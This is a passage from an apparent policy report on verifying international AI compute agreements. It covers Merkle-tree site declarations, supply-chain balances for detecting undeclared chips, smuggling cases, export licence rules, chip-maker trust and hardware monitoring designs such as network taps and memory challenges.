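If the United States suspects a site, it names the coordinates and North Korea opens that leaf, using 18 hashes. If North Korea has declared the site, the two countries plan an inspection for later. If the leaf is empty, a special inspection has to show that nothing prohibited is happening there. North Korea can reveal that a site exists without revealing its contents, because the leaf contains only a hash of the inventory. North Korea can open that hash shortly before inspectors arrive.

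The tree in the 100,000-chip example stores its records in random order, so a declarant that wanted to show it had declared nothing at a certain address would need a zero-knowledge proof covering the whole list. With the map, the declarant can show this by opening a single leaf.

A declarant could still hide a site at a location for which it submitted an empty leaf, but the leaf is a specific, dated denial that an inspection can disprove. Philippe and colleagues argue that the risk of exposure would give North Korea a reason to declare everything at the outset. That risk depends on how likely the United States is to name the right place. If there were one hidden site, 1,000 grid points chosen at random would have a 0.7% chance of including it. The scheme therefore relies on intelligence to choose the points.

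### Would the map work for data centres?

A one-arcminute grid over a rectangle that encloses China has about 8 million points. At the speed given earlier, a laptop could compute the tree that commits to them all in about 16 seconds. Philippe and colleagues note that if a grid becomes too large, other cryptographic structures can avoid storing anything for the empty points.

The size of the grid squares is a bigger difficulty. A square of about 2.6 km² might contain one military site in North Korea's mountains, but hundreds of buildings in a city. A declarant could truthfully declare one data centre and hide another in the same square. Each leaf should therefore list every building in its square that holds AI chips, and inspectors should be allowed to search the whole square. A search area of that size would not be unusually large for arms control. Wasil and colleagues note that an inspection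 under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, could cover up to 1,000 km².

The agreement would also have to define an "empty" square, which should mean one with fewer chips than an agreed threshold. Many universities and small companies own a few AI chips, and a state might not know about all of them, so an honest state would make many false statements if "empty" meant no chips at all. With a threshold, however, a state could try to spread its undeclared chips across many small sites.

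The declarant would need to commit to both a map of sites and the list of chips. It could then prove in zero knowledge that every chip's address appears on the map and that the number of chips listed at each site matches the site's declared total. To hide a site, a declarant would have to omit it from both the map and the list.

Wasil and colleagues suggest finding data centres by looking for heat and cooling equipment in satellite images and for unusual electricity use. A state could hide these signs by building underground, releasing the heat into a large body of water or placing the data centre inside a power plant. Ordinary data centres would also produce false leads. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of tens of thousands of data centres worldwide, only a small fraction of which are likely to house AI chips. A verifier could challenge many of them with little effort, but each answer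 would disclose whether the declarant had AI chips there.

Advance notice may be a greater problem for chip inspections than for nuclear ones, because nuclear material can leave particles that inspectors can swab from surfaces, while chips leave no comparable trace. Asking the declarant to open a leaf also warns it that the verifier suspects that location. The fifth site's 32,000 chips would fill about 4,000 eight-chip servers, so clearing it within 24 hours would mean removing almost three servers a minute. The declarant might manage to empty a smaller site, but the power supply and cooling equipment would probably remain, and inspectors could ask what they were for.

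States may also be reluctant to use their right to challenge. From July 2021 to June 2022, the IAEA carried out 2,262 inspections but only 140 of the less routine visits that the Additional Protocol allows, according to Hiroshima for Peace. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that states have historically not requested formal challenge inspections when a great power backed the suspected violator. The United States and China would have strong reasons to challenge each other, so this reluctance might matter more for chips in a country that one of them protects.

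Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that certain anomalies should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. The inspectorate would monitor sources such as electricity grids and semiconductor exports. This could expose the fifth site only if its electricity use or the purchase of its 30,000 undeclared chips showed up in the data.

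## Can supply-chain records reveal chips that were never declared?

Companies made the 30,000 undeclared chips, tested them, built them into servers and sold them. These companies keep records, and a declarant usually can't control what foreign companies write down. A verifier can use those records to estimate how many chips the declarant holds, then compare the estimate with the declaration.

The declarant's own records cannot reveal undeclared chips, because the declarant could delete the same 30,000 chips from all of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats ruling out hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, as a separate task from accounting for how known ones are used. Scher and Thiergart say that to keep track of chips, the parties must secure the supply chain against smuggling.

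### From wafer to scrap

An AI chip starts as a die, a rectangle of circuitry that a factory makes on a silicon wafer alongside dozens of others. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced dies. A packaging company joins one or more dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which come mainly from two or three suppliers. A server maker then installs the tested chips, often eight to a server.

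| Step | Who keeps records | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Chip factory | Wafers started and dies produced |
| Memory | Memory maker | Stacks sold to each customer |
| Packaging | Packaging company | Dies and stacks used, packages finished |
| Testing | Test company, chip designer | Working chips and their identifiers |
| Server assembly | Server maker | Which chips went into which server |
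| Sale | Seller, customs | Buyer, value and destination |
| Resale | Seller and buyer, if they choose to | New owner |
| Disposal | Owner or recycler | Chips destroyed |

Factories can often trace a die back to its wafer, but a declaration needs an identifier that the finished chip can prove cryptographically. On Nvidia's recent chips, this is the identity key stored in the fuses. Nvidia presumably installs the key around testing, since the chip needs a certificate before it ships. Before the key is installed, a verifier mostly has to rely on counts of parts.

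Those counts are still useful because they come from different companies. An Nvidia B200 contains eight stacks of memory, so anyone hiding the production of 30,000 B200s would also have to account for 240,000 stacks.

Records are much less reliable after the first sale. Resellers may keep none, and anyone can replace a label. In one US case, according to EconoTimes, prosecutors allege that a Houston warehouse stripped Nvidia's markings from its goods and relabelled them with a nonexistent brand, SANDKYAN. Relabelling would defeat a search of shipping papers but wouldn't change the keys inside the chips.

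### Working out the balance

The number of chips a declarant should hold is

$$N_{\text{expected}} = N_{\text{delivered}} - N_{\text{re-exported}} - N_{\text{destroyed}}.$$

Suppose sellers' records show that they delivered 135,000 chips to the declarant in the running example. Customs records show that 3,000 later left the country, and recyclers destroyed 1,000. The verifier therefore expects 131,000 chips, but the declaration lists 100,000, a gap of 31,000. The expected total is also 11,000 over the cap that the declarant claimed to have proved it was obeying.

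The declarant actually holds 130,000 chips, so 1,000 of the chips counted as missing don't exist. Errors like this are easy to make. If the seller recorded 450 warranty replacements a year as deliveries, but nobody recorded the return of the broken chips, a false gap of 1,000 would build up in a little over two years.

The verifier needs to know how large such errors usually are before it can interpret a gap. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with plutonium, and call the difference between the expected and measured amounts "material unaccounted for". Suppose the errors in honest declarants' balances average zero and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation *σ* of 1,000 chips. If the verifier investigates any gap above 1,645, it will wrongly suspect an honest declarant 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching a dishonest one, the number of hidden chips must be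 at least

$$1.645\sigma + 1.645\sigma \approx 3.3\sigma,$$

or about 3,300. A declarant hiding 30,000 chips would almost certainly exceed the threshold, while one hiding 2,000 would escape about a third of the time.

A country that receives more chips can hide more of them. If the standard deviation were 1% of deliveries, a country that had received five million chips would have a *σ* of 50,000, and the verifier could reliably detect only gaps above about 165,000. A declarant could also hide a smaller number of chips each year. With a *σ* of 1,000, one that hid 1,500 chips a year would have a slightly better than even chance of staying under the threshold of 1,645 in any one year. The verifier should therefore add up the gaps over several years instead of testing each year separately. If the errors in different years are independent, adding up five years' gaps would give it about a 96% chance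 of catching this declarant, with the same 5% risk of wrongly suspecting an honest one.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The difference of about 50,000 is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's own calculations allow for none of those chips having been diverted.

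### Buying through another country

The declarant can avoid the gap by keeping the purchase out of its national records, for example by having a shell company in a second country buy the 30,000 chips and secretly send them to the fifth site.

| | Declarant buys directly | Shell company buys 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered to the declarant | 135,000 | 105,000 |
| Re-exported | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Destroyed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
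| **Expected** | **131,000** | **101,000** |
| Declared | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| **Gap** | **31,000** | **1,000** |

The declarant still has 130,000 chips, but its records now balance to within the usual error. The discrepancy would be detected only if someone in the second country checked for the shell company's 30,000 chips and found them missing. If that country has not joined the agreement, perhaps nobody will have the right to check.

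Comparing two countries' customs records can sometimes expose a smuggling route. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference, but so could servers shipped through a third country or differences in how the two countries classify goods. The comparison was possible only because China published the imports. A government hiding chips from a verifier could leave them out of its statistics, and in this case Malaysia's figures would not have revealed them.

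A case in Taiwan illustrates how many countries' records a verifier might need. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege 50 servers reached China through Indonesia, 16 went there directly, and eight went through Japan and then Hong Kong. The other 56 are still in Taiwan. At eight chips per server, the 74 servers that allegedly reached China held 592 chips.

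The paperwork was allegedly false as well. Prosecutors say some defendants set up a company in Japan and created fake websites, and that an Nvidia manager was the key figure in authorising the chips' release. If so, a verifier using even Nvidia's own sales records would have identified the wrong buyer. Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations.

Researchers can trace some of these shipments from public and commercial data, but the work is slow. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, combined Chinese government records with trade and company data and identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy only a few hundred high-end chips.

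### How many chips go missing now?

Estimates of the total are far higher. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI estimates that chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s had been smuggled in by the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval 290,000 to 1.6 million). The central estimate is roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power at the time and a third of China's.

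Epoch AI combined two estimates of chip smuggling. For the first, it added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. It then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each was likely to handle, and got about 700,000.

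The two results are close, but both depend on guesses. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, with a median of 25%, and says the available evidence cannot determine the true share. Its agreement with earlier work is also weaker support than it looks, because the grey-market calculation draws on CNAS's model and another estimate, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from CNAS's figure for 2024.

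The width of these ranges is a bigger problem for a verifier than the central figures. Epoch AI's low and high estimates differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents. An agreement that relied on today's records would start with an uncertainty about China many times larger than the 30,000 chips in the example.

### The November 2026 licence rule

The US government recently extended its controls to some of the countries along these routes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires companies to have a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The bureau says these countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt, provided certain reporting requirements are met. According to The Straits Times'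 *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), the Commerce Department issued the rule on 16 November, amid reports that it had ignored smuggling.

The rule took effect on 19 November and covers transfers within the five countries as well as exports to them, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. It could therefore produce records of resales, which are otherwise hard to trace. But a shell company could lie about its plans when it buys the chips and then pass them on without applying for a licence, so the licence records would not show the transfer. Smugglers could also switch to countries the rule doesn't cover, such as Japan, where eight of the Taiwanese servers allegedly stopped, although the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list.

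The rule also covers remote access, which leaves no chips missing. The shell company in the example could keep its 30,000 chips in a real data centre in the second country and let the declarant use them over the internet. Every chip would be at its documented location, and the declarant could still use 130,000 chips. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

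Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide companies based in China or certain other countries with more computing power than about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one. If a data centre takes on such customers later, it needs a licence then. A compute agreement would need a similar provision requiring each state to declare both the chips on its own soil and any large amounts of computing power it rents abroad.

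### Matching the makers' lists

Comparing only totals can miss errors that cancel out. If sellers forgot to record 1,000 chip deliveries and the declarant left the same number of chips off its list, the totals would still match. Comparing identifiers avoids this, because each chip has to match its own record.

Chip makers could commit to their production the way a declarant commits to its holdings. Each month, Nvidia would build a Merkle tree with one salted record for every chip it had certified. Each record would contain the hash of the chip's identity key, its model and its date of manufacture. Nvidia would publish the root, then commit separately to a list of deliveries for each country. Other makers would have to do the same. Google's TPUs alone would add many records, since Broadcom, their supplier, shipped roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

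Write *M* for the set of identifiers that makers recorded as delivered to the declarant, *R* for those in its declaration, *E* for those it re-exported and *S* for those it destroyed. As far as the makers' records go, the declaration is complete only if

$$M\setminus(R\cup E\cup S)=\varnothing,$$

meaning that no delivered chip is missing from all three of the other lists. The declarant could prove this in zero knowledge, or prove how many identifiers are left over. In the first version of the example, where the declarant bought the chips directly, 31,000 would be left. The declarant would then have to account for each of those chips individually. It might clear up the 1,000 record errors by producing return slips or broken chips, but it would have no such explanation for the 30,000 at the fifth site.

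The lists for *E* and *S* need outside evidence too. Otherwise, the declarant could report that it had exported or scrapped the 30,000 chips and go on using them. For each exported chip, the agreement should require a matching entry from the country that received it. For each scrapped chip, an inspector could challenge the chip to confirm its identity and then watch it being shredded. A chip too broken to respond would need a physical examination.

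### Random chain-of-custody checks

Matching the declarant's deliveries would not expose the shell company, because those 30,000 chips are on another country's list. The verifier can address this by sampling from the makers' worldwide production instead of from any one declaration. It picks an identifier at random, asks the maker who bought the chip, asks that buyer where it went next, and continues until an inspector finds the chip or it can't be traced further.

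Such a sample can include chips that nobody has declared. If the 30,000 chips were among 20.2 million worldwide, about 2,000 random checks would give a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. The shell company could forward a nonce to the fifth site and return a valid answer, so inspectors would need to see the chip, or at least pair the challenge with a location check.

Poor record-keeping would also produce dead ends. If owners had lost track of 1% of the world's chips this way, 2,000 checks would produce about 20 innocent dead ends and only three that involved the shell company. A single dead end would prove very little, but three that led to the same small company would be suspicious, and the verifier could then ask to see everything that company had bought.

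People may notice chips that the records miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as further ways to find undeclared hardware. Moving 30,000 chips would involve drivers, warehouse workers and technicians, any of whom might talk. However, the paper says that how well whistleblowing works depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

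### If a maker helps the declarant

The comparison fails if the maker leaves the chips off its own list. If the 30,000 identifiers were missing from *M*, the declarant could prove that every delivered chip was accounted for, and a random custody check would never pick a hidden chip.

It matters who is colluding. A corrupt sales manager could approve a false buyer, as prosecutors allege in Taiwan, but could not remove a chip from a root that the maker had already published. Makers should therefore commit to each chip when they certify it, before anyone has decided where to sell it. Omitting a chip would then require control of the certification records as well as the sales department.

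If the maker itself were dishonest, the verifier would have to check its list against its suppliers' records. TSMC's records would show more dies, and the memory suppliers' records more stacks, than the list could explain. An auditor could also look for the money paid for the hidden chips. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion of sales in the Super Micro case covered about 80,000 chips, which works out to about $31,000 each. At that price, the 30,000 hidden chips would have cost over $900 million.

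Public financial data would be too coarse to reveal the 30,000 hidden chips. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's shipments from its revenue and typical prices, then compares the results with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped four million Hopper and three million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025. The hidden chips would be 0.4% of that total, so auditors would need access to individual invoices.

A maker that omitted chips would also run a lasting risk. If inspectors ever found a chip that had a valid Nvidia certificate but was missing from Nvidia's published trees, they could prove that Nvidia's list was false, no matter who owned the chip.

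### Older chips, second-hand chips and parts

Chips sold before tracking began have no committed record of this kind. Makers could reconstruct the first sale from old invoices and certificates, but many of those chips have since changed hands. An agreement could set a registration period in which owners declared their older chips without penalty. After the deadline, possessing an unregistered chip would be a violation. This would encourage honest owners to come forward but would not reveal the chips of those who didn't.

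Chips that existed before tracking began should matter less as new chips replace them. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total stock grew at that rate, the chips that existed when tracking began would provide 40% of all computing power a year later and about 6% after three years. But an agreement that limited AI development would probably slow chip production, so the older chips would remain important for longer.

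Second-hand sales need a record from both sides. The seller would report the transfer, the buyer would confirm it, and the chip would sign a fresh nonce on arrival. Until the buyer confirmed, the seller would remain responsible for the chip. Small sales might still escape detection. Epoch AI cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found more than 70 distributors of restricted chips in China in 2024, many of them selling dozens of chips a month. A state could assemble a large stock from such sellers without placing an order large enough to attract attention.

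A declarant might also import dies and memory separately and package them at home, so no foreign company would have a record of a finished chip. The balance should therefore include dies and memory stacks as well as finished chips. US regulations presume that certain advanced dies are meant for data-centre chips unless the factory or packaging company can show otherwise, and the November rule leaves designers from some countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

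### Chips made at home

Supply-chain records are least useful when the declarant makes its own chips. China already does this with AI chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories produce. If the designer, factory, memory maker and packaging company all answer to the same government, that government could have them all omit the same 30,000 chips from their records. The verifier would again be comparing the declarant's records with each other.

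Counting wafers from outside would not be enough to reveal undeclared chips, because some dies on every wafer are defective and only the factory knows how many. Suppose a factory starts a million dies and 700,000 work. It could hide 30,000 working chips by reporting them as defective, which would lower its reported yield from 70% to 67%. Yields vary by more than that as a factory gains experience, so the false figure would look ordinary.

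Inspectors would have to be in the factory to prevent this. They could count the wafers going in, watch the tests and see the defective dies destroyed. AI chips are fairly easy to tell apart from phone chips by their large amounts of fast memory, so inspectors could concentrate on the production lines that make them. If the parties could not agree on such access, they could ban the production of new AI chips, but inspectors would still need to confirm that the factories had stopped making them.

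A secret chip factory would be harder to find than a secret data centre, but also much harder to build. The most advanced factories print their finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML has supplied commercially. Tracking those machines would help rule out secret factories that use them, but not factories that use older equipment. Chinese companies have already made AI chips with such equipment.

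## Whose hardware and records can rival states rely on?

If the United States checked a Chinese declaration of Nvidia chips, it would rely on certificates from an American company. If China checked an American declaration of the same chips, it would have to rely on that company too, although the company answers to the declarant's government. The signatures would be equally valid in both cases, but they would be much weaker evidence for China. Other anchors raise the same problem, because someone has to enrol the fingerprints, run the landmarks and build the inspectors' instruments. Any of these parties could lie for either side:

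| Source of evidence | A lie that helps the verifier | A lie that helps the declarant |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's certificates | Genuine chips fail | Invented chips pass |
| Fingerprint database | Genuine chips fail | Substitute chips pass |
| Landmark operator | Nearby chips seem far away | Distant chips seem near |
| Inspectors' instruments | Working chips fail, or the instruments collect secrets | Replicas pass |

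### When the verifier's ally makes the chips

An American verifier has little reason to fear that Nvidia would forge certificates for China. A dishonest maker would be more likely to help the verifier accuse the declarant falsely. It could revoke the certificates of genuine chips, or claim to have delivered 5,000 chips that it never sent, and the declarant would struggle to prove otherwise. An agreement could prevent false delivery claims by counting a delivery only when the buyer signs for it, provided the seller keeps the chips until then.

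A failed check is therefore weak evidence for anyone who distrusts the maker. If the United States accused China on the basis of Nvidia's records alone, a third country could not tell whether China or Nvidia had lied. A fingerprint database or a landmark under American control would raise the same doubt. Inspectors from several countries could resolve some disputes by examining the chips, but they could not examine chips that existed only in the maker's records.

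The verifier can't trust every passing result either, because a company's interests differ from its government's. Taiwanese prosecutors, for example, allege that an Nvidia manager helped release chips to a false buyer.

### When the declarant makes the chips

The United States would face this problem with Chinese declarations of Huawei chips, as China would with American declarations of Nvidia chips. The maker could certify keys stored in ordinary computers, which could then sign nonces for chips that never existed. It could give one chip two identity keys, or certify a powerful chip as a weaker model. It could also copy every private key at the factory, so the declarant would not need a laboratory to extract one. A valid signature would then show only that the declarant's own industry supported the claim.

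Fingerprints depend less on the chip maker, because the verifier's inspectors can enrol the chips themselves. But if a corrupt inspector gave the declarant the seeds, the declarant could record the right answers in advance and replay them from another machine.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that an attacker could tamper with a landmark's clock or distort the measurements that operators use to convert delays into distances. An internet provider working with the attacker would make this easier. They recommend using many well-protected landmarks, and cite a method that still works when some of them are dishonest. A simple version assumes that at most, say, two landmarks are dishonest and accepts a location only if at least three separately confirm it, so that at least one of the three must be honest.

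When the declarant makes the chips, the best evidence is probably computation that the chips perform in front of inspectors. The timed matrix test on a disconnected server does not depend on the chip's maker or certificate. Testing many servers at once would stop the declarant from passing off one processor as several.

### China's suspicions about the H20

Chinese officials have raised the possibility of hidden functions in American chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip sold in China. According to Xinhua (2025), the regulator asked Nvidia to explain the alleged security risks and submit proof. The regulator noted that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips (the Chip Security Act dates from May 2025), and claimed that unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies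 were mature, according to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*.

Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone control or access them remotely, as Fortune (2025) reports. Its post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also denies that such features exist and opposes building them. Nvidia argues that a hardware kill switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit, and compares the idea to the Clipper Chip, a US encryption chip from 1993 with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Nvidia does support monitoring software that customers knowingly choose to use.

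Despite the denial, by 12 August Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to people quoted in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

Neither side's statements establish whether the H20 has a hidden function. The regulator cited politicians and experts rather than a specific flaw, and Nvidia had a commercial reason to deny the claim. Nvidia has since moved closer to the tracking China feared, though openly and through software. Under its November 2026 announcement, some foreign cloud companies would have to use Fleet Intelligence, which is hard to call voluntary.

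An identity check only requires a chip to sign an answer, so it is not a kill switch. But China would have to trust that the security processor signing the answer does nothing else, and Nvidia publishes few details of how that processor works.

### The case for security built into chips

O'Gara, Kulp and their co-authors draw on a 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They argue that chips are a good place to enforce rules about AI because chips, unlike data and algorithms, cannot be copied and sent around the world, and because a few companies dominate the supply chain. If chips could report on themselves reliably, verifiers could check them remotely without seeing the owner's models or data. Some of this might need only new firmware or drivers, because recent chips already have features such as attestation.

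Two of their proposals could help find undeclared chips. In one, each chip would check the cryptographic identity of any chip it connected to, and would refuse to connect to more than a set number. This would prevent a declarant from adding unlisted chips to a declared cluster.

The other proposal, offline licensing, could work even at a secret site. Each chip would need a digital licence to do a fixed amount of computing. The licence would name the chip's device identifier, so no other chip could use it, and carry a serial number, so the chip could not use it twice. When the licence ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until its owner got another. The declarant with 130,000 chips could either request licences for all of them, which would reveal the 30,000 it had not declared, or let those 30,000 slow down or stop.

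This anchor deals with completeness more directly than any other, but it requires the kind of remote control that both the Chinese regulator and Nvidia oppose. Whoever issued the licences could cripple a rival's AI industry by withholding them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a proposal to require approval from all or most of a group of governments, but no detailed design exists. Sharing control would also not reassure a state that suspected the chipmaker of building some chips without the licence check.

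To stop owners from tampering with their chips, O'Gara and colleagues suggest several layers of protection, including mathematical proofs that critical software works correctly and hardware that disables itself when someone opens it. In a cluster of thousands of chips, even rare false alarms from a sensitive tamper detector could interrupt work. Changes to chip design could also take years to reach production, and factories would keep making chips without them in the meantime.

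### Cankaya's design without a mutually trusted chip

Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends giving up on chips that two rival states can both trust. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft, he assumes that a state can trust only processors made and assembled at home. Inspecting foreign chips would not be enough, because researchers have built a malicious circuit by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, and even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal it. Cankaya adds that nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

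His design therefore puts most of its security outside the AI chips. Guards or cameras watch who enters a data centre and which machines they touch, while sensors look for hidden radio or sound signals. All outside communication from a group of servers passes through a network tap, a simple device that copies the traffic. The system then works as follows:

1. The tap hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes out of the building.
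2. The declarant receives the same hashes and recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic, to check that the tap is not leaking anything else.
3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the declarant supplies the data behind them to an isolated room in the data centre.
4. At least three computers in the room, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, repeat the work and check whether it was allowed.
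5. A result leaves the room only if the computers agree.

Each side needs to trust only its own equipment. The computers should come from different supply chains and share as little software as possible, because a common flaw could let an attacker corrupt them all. Cankaya wants the whole system to be ready within weeks or months and to cost less than 10%, ideally less than 1%, of the price of the hardware it monitors. Nobody has built the system, so these figures are targets. He describes his analysis of possible attacks as under-developed.

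The system mainly monitors what known chips are doing, so only some of its parts would help to count them:

| Part of the design | Use in counting chips |
|---|---|
| Guards and perimeter checks | Reveal chips entering or leaving a declared site |
| Random hardware inspections | Could reveal replicas and unlisted chips at a declared site |
| Comparing output with declared hardware | Could reveal extra chips in a monitored group |
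| Memory challenges | Could reveal missing hardware |
| Network taps and hashes | None directly, but they supply data for the output comparison |
| Isolated evaluation room | None directly, because it checks workloads |

Cankaya proposes a memory challenge, which fills a machine's memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen pieces within a short deadline. The test is meant to show that no space remains for a hidden workload, but it could also help count chips. If each of the 30,000 chips declared at Site 2 had 80 gigabytes of memory, as Nvidia's H100 does, together they should hold 2.4 petabytes. If replicas had taken the place of 2,000 chips, 160 terabytes would be missing.

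The declarant could not easily make up the shortfall from elsewhere. Reading local memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while reading a very fast disk takes about 3 microseconds and fetching data through fibre from a site 20 km away would take at least 200 microseconds. But the declarant could install ordinary server memory beside the replicas, so the verifier would also have to test the processors. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a network probe can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

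### Which approach suits a declaration?

The two approaches overlap more than Cankaya's recommendation suggests. He would still use hardware keys, seals and fingerprints as extra layers, and O'Gara and colleagues say mechanisms that can be added to existing hardware would be especially valuable. Both works also consider a declarant that would spend heavily on cheating but wants to avoid getting caught. Such a declarant has to evade every check, because failing one is enough to expose it.

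They disagree mainly about where to put the effort. If engineers could show that a chip had no hidden functions and that its owner could not alter it, on-chip security would be far more convenient, because it would work in warehouses and small data centres without resident guards. Nobody can yet show this to a rival state's satisfaction, so Cankaya's approach looks sounder for an agreement covering large declared sites in the next few years. It would not help at the undeclared fifth site, which would have no guards or taps. Licensing might help there, but it would require chips that don't exist yet.

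### Measuring twice and inspecting together

Rival states can reduce the need for trust by measuring the same thing separately. For example, inspectors and the declarant could each time a chip's computing task with their own clock and accept the result only if the two times match. Each side trusts its own clock, so a matching result should convince both. A rigged clock can prevent a match, but it cannot produce a false result that both sides accept.

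Disagreement does not show who cheated, or whether anyone did, because equipment can also fail. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for common faults in advance and to agree on how to investigate the rest. He also notes that a device could leak information through deliberate failures, each conveying one bit. The agreement should therefore cap the number of failures allowed before an investigation.

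Joint inspection works best for simple instruments. Cankaya's taps would use optical splitters, which in their simplest form are glass fibres fused together so that light from one passes into two. Both sides could examine a splitter under a microscope and see that it contains no electronics. They could also bring ten identical splitters, pick one at random to install and dismantle the other nine. If one of the ten had been rigged, they would have a 90% chance of dismantling it. This would not work for a processor with a flaw they could not see even after taking it apart.

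### Why two hash functions are easier than two chips

The combined hash in Perry and Zhukov's warhead system applies duplication to cryptography:

$$H(x)=H_{\text{US}}(x)\,\|\,H_{\text{RU}}(x).$$

The commitment stays binding if either hash function is sound, because a changed record would have to match both halves. If Russia had secretly weakened its own function, a changed record would still fail to match the American half. The United States and China could do the same with SHA-256 and SM3, a Chinese standard that also produces 256-bit hashes. With both functions, opening a record in the 100,000-chip declaration would take only 1,088 bytes of hashes instead of 544.

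To strengthen secrecy, which joining the hashes does not do, the declarant could split each record into two random-looking pieces that are meaningless apart and commit to each piece with a different function. An attacker would then have to break both functions to read the record but only one to change it, so this simple method gives up the protection against alteration that joining the hashes provides.

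Duplication suits hash functions because they are public procedures. Each side can write its own software, run it on its own computer and compare every bit of the output. But only the AI chip itself is supposed to be able to produce its signature, so the verifier cannot repeat the signature on its own machine without copying the chip's key, and then the signature would no longer prove which chip made it. Adding a second security processor from the verifier's country would not fully solve this, because whoever assembled the package could interfere with both processors.

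The verifier can repeat a chip's calculations, but different chips may round numbers differently. So that the results are identical, Cankaya would have the declarant record details such as the hardware model, the software versions and the number of requests the chip processed together. The verifier's computers could then imitate the original rounding.

Matching results would still not rule out spying. A device could give the right answer while hiding a message in its exact timing or in small variations in its light signal. Cankaya would have the declarant receive each outgoing signal and resend it with its own equipment at altered times, which removes such messages. A splitter would return a copy to the verifier's device, which could check that the declarant had not changed the content.

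The equipment that checks a result can be much simpler than the equipment that produced it. In the inspectors' matrix test, for example, a laptop can check the work of a powerful AI chip. In Cankaya's evaluation room, a small trusted device would send the inputs to a powerful untrusted one but withhold the answer that the declarant had claimed, so the untrusted device would have to do the calculation instead of copying the answer. A state that wanted to make its own trusted equipment would therefore not need to make advanced AI chips, although many states could not make even the simpler ones.

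### Which mechanisms are ready?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Its main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. These include meters that count a chip's calculations, cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model, and switches that disable a chip. The paper cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

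The outlook is better for counting chips. The paper rates physical inspections and trade-data analysis as deployable now, and chip registries and software-based location checks as near-term. Inspections and registries are exceptions to its main finding because it rates them as well suited to a treaty. Commercial versions of attestation are near-term, but a version that could withstand a state with physical access to the chips still needs research. These ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, and companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private.

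The paper also argues that states are unlikely to attack chips one by one in a laboratory, because doing so for thousands of chips would cost too much. According to the paper, the greater risk is that a state could insert a flaw during design or manufacturing and compromise an entire production run. Stronger casings would not prevent that, because the flaw would already be inside.

This risk may grow as more countries learn to make advanced chips. The paper suggests that distributed training and new factories could erode today's control over chip production by sometime between 2032 and 2036. On-chip mechanisms might have only just become widespread by then, and more of the chips verifiers had to check would come from the declarant's own factories.

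## How much confidentiality is lost in tying a declaration to real chips?

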